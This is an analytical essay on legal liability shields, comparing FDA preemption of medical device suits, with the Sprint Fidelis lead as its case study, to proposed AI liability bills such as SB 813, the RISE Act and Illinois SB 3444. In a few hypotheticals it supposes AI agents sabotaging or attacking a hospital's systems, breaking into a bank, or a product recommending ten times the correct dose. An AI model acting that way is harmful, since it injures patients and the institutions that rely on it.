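Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead, which carried shocks from an implanted defibrillator to the heart, was thinner than most earlier leads. Doctors expected thin leads to be easier to implant and less likely to cause blood clots, according to *Transvenous Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillator (ICD) Lead Performance*. The FDA approved the lead through a supplement, and doctors began implanting it in 2004. About 268,000 people had received one by October 2007, when Medtronic recalled it because the wires could fracture.

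A broken lead could fail to deliver a shock the patient needed, or deliver painful shocks for no reason. The leads were implicated in more than 100 deaths, according to MedCity News' *Appeal plaintiffs fail to show Medtronic hid Sprint Fidelis problems* (2010). Medtronic said they were a possible or likely contributing factor in only 13.

The defect would have been hard to find before the lead went on sale. Medtronic's data showed that the Sprint Fidelis was 1.4% less reliable than its Sprint Quattro lead, as reported in the Southeast Texas Record's *Citing federal preemption, MDL judge dismisses hundreds of Medtronic suits*. That gap would mean about 3,750 additional failures across 268,000 patients, but only about four in a trial of 300, which could easily be chance. A requirement for new clinical data might therefore not have revealed the defect, and the shield leaves patients without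 a remedy for defects of this kind.

The Sprint Fidelis suits were the first mass injury litigation in which a court applied *Riegel*, according to Faegre Drinker (2009). In January 2009 Richard Kyle, a federal judge in Minnesota, dismissed hundreds of claims. He accepted that some patients had been injured and wrote that the court was "not unsympathetic to their plight", as MPO's *Federal Court Dismisses Suits Against Medtronic* (2009) reports. But he thought only Congress could help them. A state judge dismissed more than 600 other suits that October. Both judges rejected the patients' argument that the recall invalidated the FDA's approval of the lead, according to The Gray Sheet's *Another Fidelis dismissal*. A federal appeals court upheld Kyle's decision in October 2010.

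Medtronic still agreed to pay $268m to settle all the suits, MedCity News reports. That is about $1,000 for each person who had received a lead. The company may have wanted to end the expense and uncertainty, since some members of Congress were trying to reverse *Riegel*.

The FDA can withdraw an approval, unlike the wildlife officials who promised landowners "No Surprises". But it must first give the manufacturer notice and a hearing, and the shield lasts until the approval is withdrawn. Goodwin's *Medical Device Preemption After Riegel* (2009) describes *Blunt*, in which the manufacturer of a device that tended to short-circuit had won approval for a new version that corrected the problem. The court held that the manufacturer could still sell the old version, so the shield still applied to it.

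The shield can weaken a company's reasons to replace a faulty design. Suppose a company expects to sell 100,000 implants, and a $20m redesign would cut failures from 2% to 1%. Without the shield, if each failure led to $50,000 in damages, the redesign would save the company $50m and it would go ahead. With the shield, the redesign would save nothing in damages, so the company would pay for it only if it expected doctors to abandon the old model or the FDA to step in.

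### Experts, juries and capture

Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the *Riegel* opinion, argued that the FDA is better placed than a jury to judge a dangerous device. As with vaccines, the patients a device helps "are not represented in court", but the FDA has to consider them too. The FDA once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of those who used it survived, because a device can be very risky and still be better than the alternatives.

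Supporters also argue that the shield keeps useful devices available. The Heritage Foundation's *Killing Americans by Stifling Medical Innovation* opposed the 2009 bill to reverse *Riegel* because new devices need large investments and protection from unnecessary liability risk. The vaccine shortage and the withdrawal of implant suppliers make this argument plausible. But Justice John Paul Stevens, who voted with the majority, found nothing in the history of the 1976 law to suggest that Congress thought lawsuits had held back medical devices.

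Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, pointed out that the FDA reviews new drugs at least as rigorously as devices, yet patients had sued drug companies for decades after the agency began approving drugs in 1938. She would have let Medtronic use the FDA's approval of the catheter as evidence to the jury that the company had been careful. This seems a sensible compromise, because the jury could give a thorough review a lot of weight, but a careless one would not automatically defeat the patient's claim.

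The case for the shield depends on how well the FDA reviews devices. Critics worry that the agency is too close to the industry, because device companies have paid fees towards reviews since 2002 and reviewers may hope to work for those companies later. Neither concern shows that the FDA has approved a bad device, and the fees also pay for reviewers the agency might not otherwise have. A more basic problem is that the agency relies mainly on studies that the maker runs or pays for.

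Those studies are often weaker than the ones usually expected for drugs. Only 36% of the main trials behind new high-risk heart devices approved between 2005 and 2020 assigned patients to treatments at random, according to *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials*. Randomized trials of implants are difficult to run, so the low share isn't clear evidence of regulatory capture.

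*Left to Their Own Devices* describes how the FDA was slow to demand full applications for high-risk types of device that had been on sale before 1976, partly because it had too few resources. In 1990 Congress gave the agency until December 1996 to require full review of each type or move it to a lower risk class.

Lack of staff also led the FDA to keep evidence from the public. In the 1990s, about 15 employees were reviewing thousands of reports of injuries and malfunctions every month. To save work, the agency let makers of certain devices send quarterly summaries instead, which did not appear in its public database. The FDA said the database could not handle their format. Galasso and Luo report that this programme received 5.8 million reports between 1999 and 2019, compared with 8.2 million in the public database, so about 41% of the reports were hidden. Public reports made lawsuits more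 likely but hidden ones did not, so the programme also reduced the companies' risk of being sued.

### What changed after *Riegel*

Companies seem to have responded to the new protection. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that approvals in high-risk product categories rose relative to those in low-risk ones after the decision. This could mean that useful devices reached patients who would otherwise have gone without, or that companies sold devices they would once have considered too dangerous. Doctors also changed how they treated patients, perhaps because injured people who could no longer sue the manufacturer had more reason to sue the doctor.

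Galasso and Luo found that litigation against devices with premarket approval fell after 2008. They also found that defendants introduced about 40% fewer new products during a lawsuit. Cases lasted about seven years on average, and defendants' applications to the FDA recovered within about two years after the cases ended. However, devices introduced during or after the litigation were safer than earlier ones. A legal shield may therefore bring new devices to patients sooner but remove some of the pressure to make them safer.

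Some evidence suggests that liability can also help reduce serious harm, as regulators try to do. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied types of device for which the FDA had relaxed its rules. Companies developed more and better technologies, while severe injuries and deaths did not increase overall and fell where companies faced greater liability. This supports lighter review for some products, but only if injured people can still sue. *Riegel*, by contrast, protects companies from most suits in return for stricter review. Medical devices are also much better understood than frontier AI, and Rogers found that severe events fell for mature technologies too.

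### Approving a model that keeps changing

The heart implants studied by Rome and colleagues averaged 2.6 supplements a year, excluding manufacturing changes. An AI developer that updated its model every two weeks would make 26 changes a year, as many as the average implant in the study had in ten years.

Reviewing all 26 updates a year in full, at 1,200 hours each, would take 31,200 hours, or the work of about 16 full-time staff. A frontier developer could easily pay for that. Finishing each review before the next update arrived would be harder, and knowing what to check would be harder still. FDA staff can draw on decades of reports about broken leads and burst catheters, while a new AI agency would have almost no record of which test results predict harm.

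An overworked AI regulator would probably create a quick route for updates, as the FDA did for devices. This could be reasonable if legal protection depended on how closely the regulator had looked. *Lohr* roughly followed that principle by letting patients sue over devices that had passed only a 20-hour check for equivalence. Supplements weakened it by extending full protection to designs with no new clinical data. An AI law could let a developer release a minor update after a quick check but keep the developer fully liable for any harm it caused until the reviewer had repeated the important tests.

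A recall may not end the danger either. After the settlement, about 143,000 Sprint Fidelis leads were still active in American patients, and doctors advised against routinely replacing them because the surgery was also risky. Copies of an AI model may likewise stay in use after a recall if its weights have been released. If the developer kept its legal shield for those copies, it would have little financial reason to help contain the harm.

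Device patients at least have a doctor who can explain the risks before they agree to an implant. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no such choice, which makes it harder to justify leaving them without compensation. A legislature that wanted to give AI developers a shield as strong as the one in *Riegel* could require them to pay into a fund for the people the shield prevented from suing.

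## Bills that would trade safety reports for legal protection

Medical device makers earn legal protection by letting the FDA examine the device first. In 2025 and 2026, four American proposals offered AI developers legal protection with much less scrutiny. Two relied on private certifiers: a plan by the policy researcher Dean Ball and the first draft of a California bill, SB 813. The other two, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act and Illinois SB 3444, offered protection mainly in exchange for publishing documents about the developers' models.

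By December 2026, none of the four bills had become law with its liability shield. California enacted SB 813, but the final version protects nobody from liability.

| Proposal | What the developer must do | Liability it escapes | Who checks | Who can withdraw the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan | Pass a yearly audit by a licensed private body | Harm from other people's misuse of its model, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent | The private body | The private body; the government can also revoke that body's licence |
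| SB 813, March 2025 draft | Obtain a private organisation's certificate | Injury and property damage, unless its misconduct was intentional | The private organisation | The private organisation; the attorney general can also end its power to certify |
| RISE Act | Publish and update documents about the product | Errors when professionals use the product for clients, unless it was reckless or acted wilfully | Nobody before the harm | A court, if the developer broke the conditions |
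| SB 3444 | Publish a safety protocol and a report, and follow the protocol until release | Catastrophes, unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly | Nobody before the harm | A court, if the developer broke the conditions |

### From Ball's plan to California SB 813

Ball set out his plan in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit the developers that chose to join. Nobody could then sue a certified developer for harm that other people caused by misusing its model, such as fraud committed with a chatbot.

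Under the first draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), the attorney general would appoint private organisations, for three years at a time, to certify that developers had taken "heightened care". A certificate would defeat any claim for injury or property damage, even if the defendant had been reckless.

The draft of SB 813 would also have protected businesses that used a certified model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the draft, gives a hypothetical example of a company that notices serious faults in its self-driving cars, sends them onto public streets anyway and kills a pedestrian. If the software had a certificate, the family could not sue the company or the developer.

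The committee also feared a race to the bottom, because certifiers could attract customers by lowering their standards. A lax certifier risked nothing worse than losing its appointment. Suppose, as an invented example, that a certifier has 20 clients who each pay $3m a year, and that five would leave if it became stricter. Strictness would cost it $15m a year. If being lax carried a 2% yearly chance of a disaster that ended its appointment, and losing the appointment cost it at most three years' income, or $180m, the expected cost of being lax would be at most $3.6m a year. The certifier would therefore stay lax. A legislature could make certifiers pay for the harm, but a business with an income of $60m a year could not cover a $1bn disaster.

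The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself and estimated that only a handful of organisations would qualify. Each certifier would have audited its own independence from the AI industry. The attorney general would have had to appoint at least one certifier and could not have changed that certifier's plan.

A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought independent experts could keep up with AI better than a government agency could. Consumer Attorneys of California opposed it, arguing that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards, and that injured people should not lose their rights if the standards turned out to be bad.

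Business groups also opposed the bill, even though it would have given businesses legal protection. The California Chamber of Commerce found terms such as "heightened care" too vague and objected to excluding industry from the certifying organisations. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the state to use established standards bodies instead of creating new ones.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken its legal protection for developers. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the May 2025 version contained a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care, which a court would have accepted until claimants produced evidence against it.

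The bill that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither the immunity nor the presumption. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer can show the jury that it passed an audit, and the injured person can reply that the auditor missed the danger. Justice Ginsburg wanted much the same rule for medical devices. The law also doesn't make anybody liable solely for failing to meet one of its standards, but people can still bring ordinary negligence claims.

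The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. A state agency has until the start of 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending or removing them. Developers do not have to hire one. A verifier may take money from the company it assesses, as long as the amount does not depend on the result. This rule stops a developer from paying only for a favourable report, but it does not stop the developer from choosing a different verifier the following year.

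The software trade group BSA objected that the state risked favouring particular tests before the methods had matured. This concern is reasonable because developers keep finding new kinds of failure, and it would be more serious if passing those tests still brought immunity.

### The RISE Act and the professionals who use AI

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act; U.S. Congress, 2025) in June 2025. The bill would shield an AI developer from liability for mistakes its product makes when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product in work for a client. To qualify, the developer would first have to publish a model card and a model specification. The model card describes the training data, test results, limitations and safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions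 that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden ones that the developer supplies before a user types anything.

Outsiders would learn more from these documents than from many safety reports. A hospital could compare the published instructions with what the product did. The developer could leave out only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing.

Sen. Cynthia Lummis says the bill does not create blanket immunity and that professionals remain responsible for their advice (Lummis's office, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). An injured patient could still sue the doctor, which gives doctors a reason to choose safer products. But a doctor is liable only for carelessness, so if a careful doctor relied on a product whose error nobody in the clinic could have spotted, the patient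 might have no claim against anyone.

The bill also gives developers 30 days to update their documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its product sometimes recommends ten times the correct dose. If a patient receives such a dose on 20 March, the developer keeps its immunity even if it has told no one, unless its silence was reckless. If the patient receives the dose on 5 April instead, and the missing update caused the injury, the developer loses its immunity. A month may be reasonable for rewriting a technical document, but it is a long time for doctors to go without a warning about a dangerous fault.

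No agency would read the documents. A court would consider them only after somebody had sued, and would have to decide whether the model card was at least as rigorous as those of the developer's competitors. That standard could improve the documents if one company set a good example, but a vague model card would qualify if the competitors' were all vague too.

PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill was to take effect on 1 December 2025, but that date passed without a vote. Unless Congress enacts it first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

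### Illinois SB 3444: a shield for the worst disasters

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would free the developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill uses nearly the same numbers as the ARCH Act, but the ARCH Act would make liability stricter.

A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1bn in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Ordinary law would still cover smaller disasters.

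This creates a strange cutoff. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI agent sabotages a hospital's systems, that damages are $10m per death, and that claimants have a 50% chance of proving negligence. If 99 patients die and nobody else is seriously hurt, the developer's expected liability is $495m. If one more patient dies, it owes nothing unless it was reckless. A safety measure that cut the death toll from 110 to 95 would raise the developer's expected liability from zero to $475m. After the disaster, the developer's lawyers would have a strong reason to argue that the 100th death counted toward the cutoff, even though no executive would want more people to die.

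To get the shield, a developer must publish a safety protocol and follow it until the model's release, when it must also publish a report on its test results. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of topics such as the developer's tests, danger thresholds and safeguards. The developer may remove trade secrets and other proprietary information and, unlike under the RISE Act, does not have to explain why.

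Because the shield requires developers to follow their protocol, a court could refuse to apply it if a developer promised a test and skipped it. But this gives developers a reason to promise little, and the bill lets them describe only what they "may" do when a model reaches a danger threshold. The requirement also ends at release, so a developer has to say how it will monitor a model in use but would not lose the shield for failing to monitor it.

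A developer would not need to publish anything new for a model if it doesn't reasonably foresee a material difference between that model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. This is similar to the FDA's 510(k) route for devices that resemble older ones, except that here the developer decides whether the two models are alike. A court could later find that decision unreasonable, but by then the harm would have happened.

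A developer that already has a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The federal route would at least bring in an outside tester. But the shield depends on signing the agreement, so the developer would keep the shield even if the agency found the model dangerous.

### Why this reverses the penalty default

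SB 3444 starts with ordinary negligence law rather than the harsh rule of a penalty default, so a careful developer would owe nothing even without the bill's liability shield. Developers who were careless but not reckless therefore gain the most from it.

Suppose a developer expects to owe $200m for catastrophes if it skips a precaution. The precaution costs $50m, and a court would accept it as reasonable care. Writing and publishing the documents costs $2m.

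| | Cost without the precaution | Cost with the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $200m | $50m |
| SB 3444, after publishing | $2m | $52m |

Under negligence the developer saves $150m by taking the precaution, whereas under SB 3444 it saves $50m by skipping it. The incentive to skip it would remain even if the documents were accurate, because nobody has to judge whether the safeguards they describe are good enough.

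The exception for recklessness would prevent some of this. A developer is usually reckless if it knows about a serious risk and ignores it, so one that released a model after reading an alarming test result might lose its legal protection. But a developer that never ran the test would be harder to accuse of recklessness. The chatbot lawsuits suggest that companies already have reasons to avoid creating evidence, and a rule that depends on what a company knew would give them another.

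As other states passed safety laws, the extra work developers would have to do to qualify for the bill's protection also shrank. SB 3444 treats a developer as complying if it complies with another state's "substantially similar" safety law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. If a court considered the two laws similar enough, a developer that obeyed California's would get legal protection in Illinois without doing anything more.

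SB 3444's shield begins at $1bn, which the largest developers could pay, so defenders can't justify all of it by arguing that no company could pay for a $1tn disaster. When Congress limited the liability of vaccine makers and nuclear operators, it also arranged for money to pay the victims, but SB 3444 has no fund and does not require insurance.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the law that passed instead

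OpenAI supported SB 3444. The company said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology, according to Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. OpenAI also said it hoped state laws would inform a national framework.

Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The shield would have covered Anthropic too, which makes its opposition harder to dismiss as self-interest. But a company can also benefit from looking more responsible than its rival. Anthropic backed a different bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety plans and made developers liable when their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

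Two law professors who study AI liability also criticised SB 3444. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that the law usually holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness was "setting the bar very low". Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for meeting a weak requirement.

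SB 3444 has not reached a vote. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), it missed several committee deadlines and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026. It will lapse in January 2027, when the legislature's two-year term ends, unless legislators revive it.

Illinois instead passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July and which takes effect in January 2027. Capitol News Illinois reports that the law covers companies with more than $500m in annual revenue whose models require massive computing power. These companies must report on the possibility that their models could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Pritzker contrasted the law with an approach that would push costs "onto ordinary people".

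SB 315 gives developers no legal protection in return for publishing their safety plans, which undermines the main argument for SB 3444. If a state can order developers to publish these plans, it does not need to offer immunity in exchange. Immunity might be worth offering for something harder to order, such as expensive research into a danger nobody yet understands, but SB 3444 did not ask for that.

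However, Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* points out that SB 315 gives individuals no right to sue, so victims would still have to rely on other laws.

### The federal argument over liability

The Trump administration has opposed new safety rules partly by pointing to liability. Eastland (October 2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks wanted to hold developers financially responsible for the safety of their products, and that both argued existing liability laws would work better than new rules. That position would be hard to defend alongside a general liability waiver for developers, because it relies on lawsuits in place of regulation.

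Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough. Few precedents show who must pay when an AI agent causes harm, or how careful its developer has to be. Ben Hayum, of the Center for a New American Security, said it was also unclear whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do.

On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to report incidents involving their models immediately and repair the harm. In November it recommended relief instead, although the reports differ on who would receive it.

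Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian account based on Bloomberg's reporting, says a White House task force asked agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* instead describes relief for companies that suffer such attacks because AI has overwhelmed their defences. Under this version, a bank that an AI agent had broken into would benefit, but the agent's developer would not. Both accounts concern action by government agencies, so victims could presumably still sue.

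If the relief does cover developers, it offers a better trade than SB 3444 does. A developer would have to report a particular failure, which the government might not otherwise learn about, and the relief would end after a year unless officials extended it. Under SB 3444, a developer could finish its documents before anything went wrong and keep the protection indefinitely.

Members of Congress have been considering several competing bills. One is the draft CLAIM Act from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. These include people who never used the product, such as patients in a hospital that an AI agent had attacked. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends, Trahan will have to start again in the next one.

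Anthropic has also sent members of Congress a draft bill. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, it would make the largest developers test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular outside reviews. Reviewers would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent danger. Baker Botts lists no liability shield among the provisions, but the bill would override some state laws on disclosure and outside evaluation. Among federal agencies, only the Commerce Department could try to suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a judge. In early November the bill was still a private draft.

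### Telling capture from lobbying

OpenAI's support for SB 3444 was lobbying, and so is Anthropic's draft bill. Lobbying differs from capture, in which officials come to serve the companies. A company that lobbies may give legislators useful information, and they can refuse what it asks for. In Illinois, a competitor and several experts publicly objected to SB 3444, and the bill stalled.

Fathom had a conflict of interest in sponsoring SB 813, which would have created a market for a service it hoped to sell. But the committee described the conflict openly, McNerney agreed that certifiers should have to report on their directors and donors, and the final law has no shield. The bill is therefore poor evidence of capture, though it does show that certifiers as well as developers can gain from an exemption rule.

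The California agency that writes the criteria for verifiers must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Companies will probably get some of the criteria they want. Their engineers may be right about which tests work, so this alone would not be regulatory capture. The evidence of capture would be much stronger if the agency repeatedly adopted companies' proposals against the advice of its own experts and gave no reasons. Outsiders could check this if the agency published each proposal with its response.

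Evidence about individual approvals would be stronger. Suppose a verifier gets most of its income from one developer, and approves 19 of that developer's 20 models but only 12 of 20 from other companies. That developer might simply build safer models. To check, the state could pay a second team to test all 40 models without knowing who made them or what the first verifier had decided. If the developer's models did no better than the rest, that would suggest the verifier was favouring its main client.

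SB 3444 has no reviewer, so there would have been no reviewer capture to investigate. The legislature would have directly given developers the legal protection that a captured reviewer might have granted. Under the law California passed, a lenient verifier can give a developer only a favourable audit, which a jury is free to disbelieve. If a later legislature attached immunity to that audit, the audit could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and developers would have a much stronger reason to influence verifiers.
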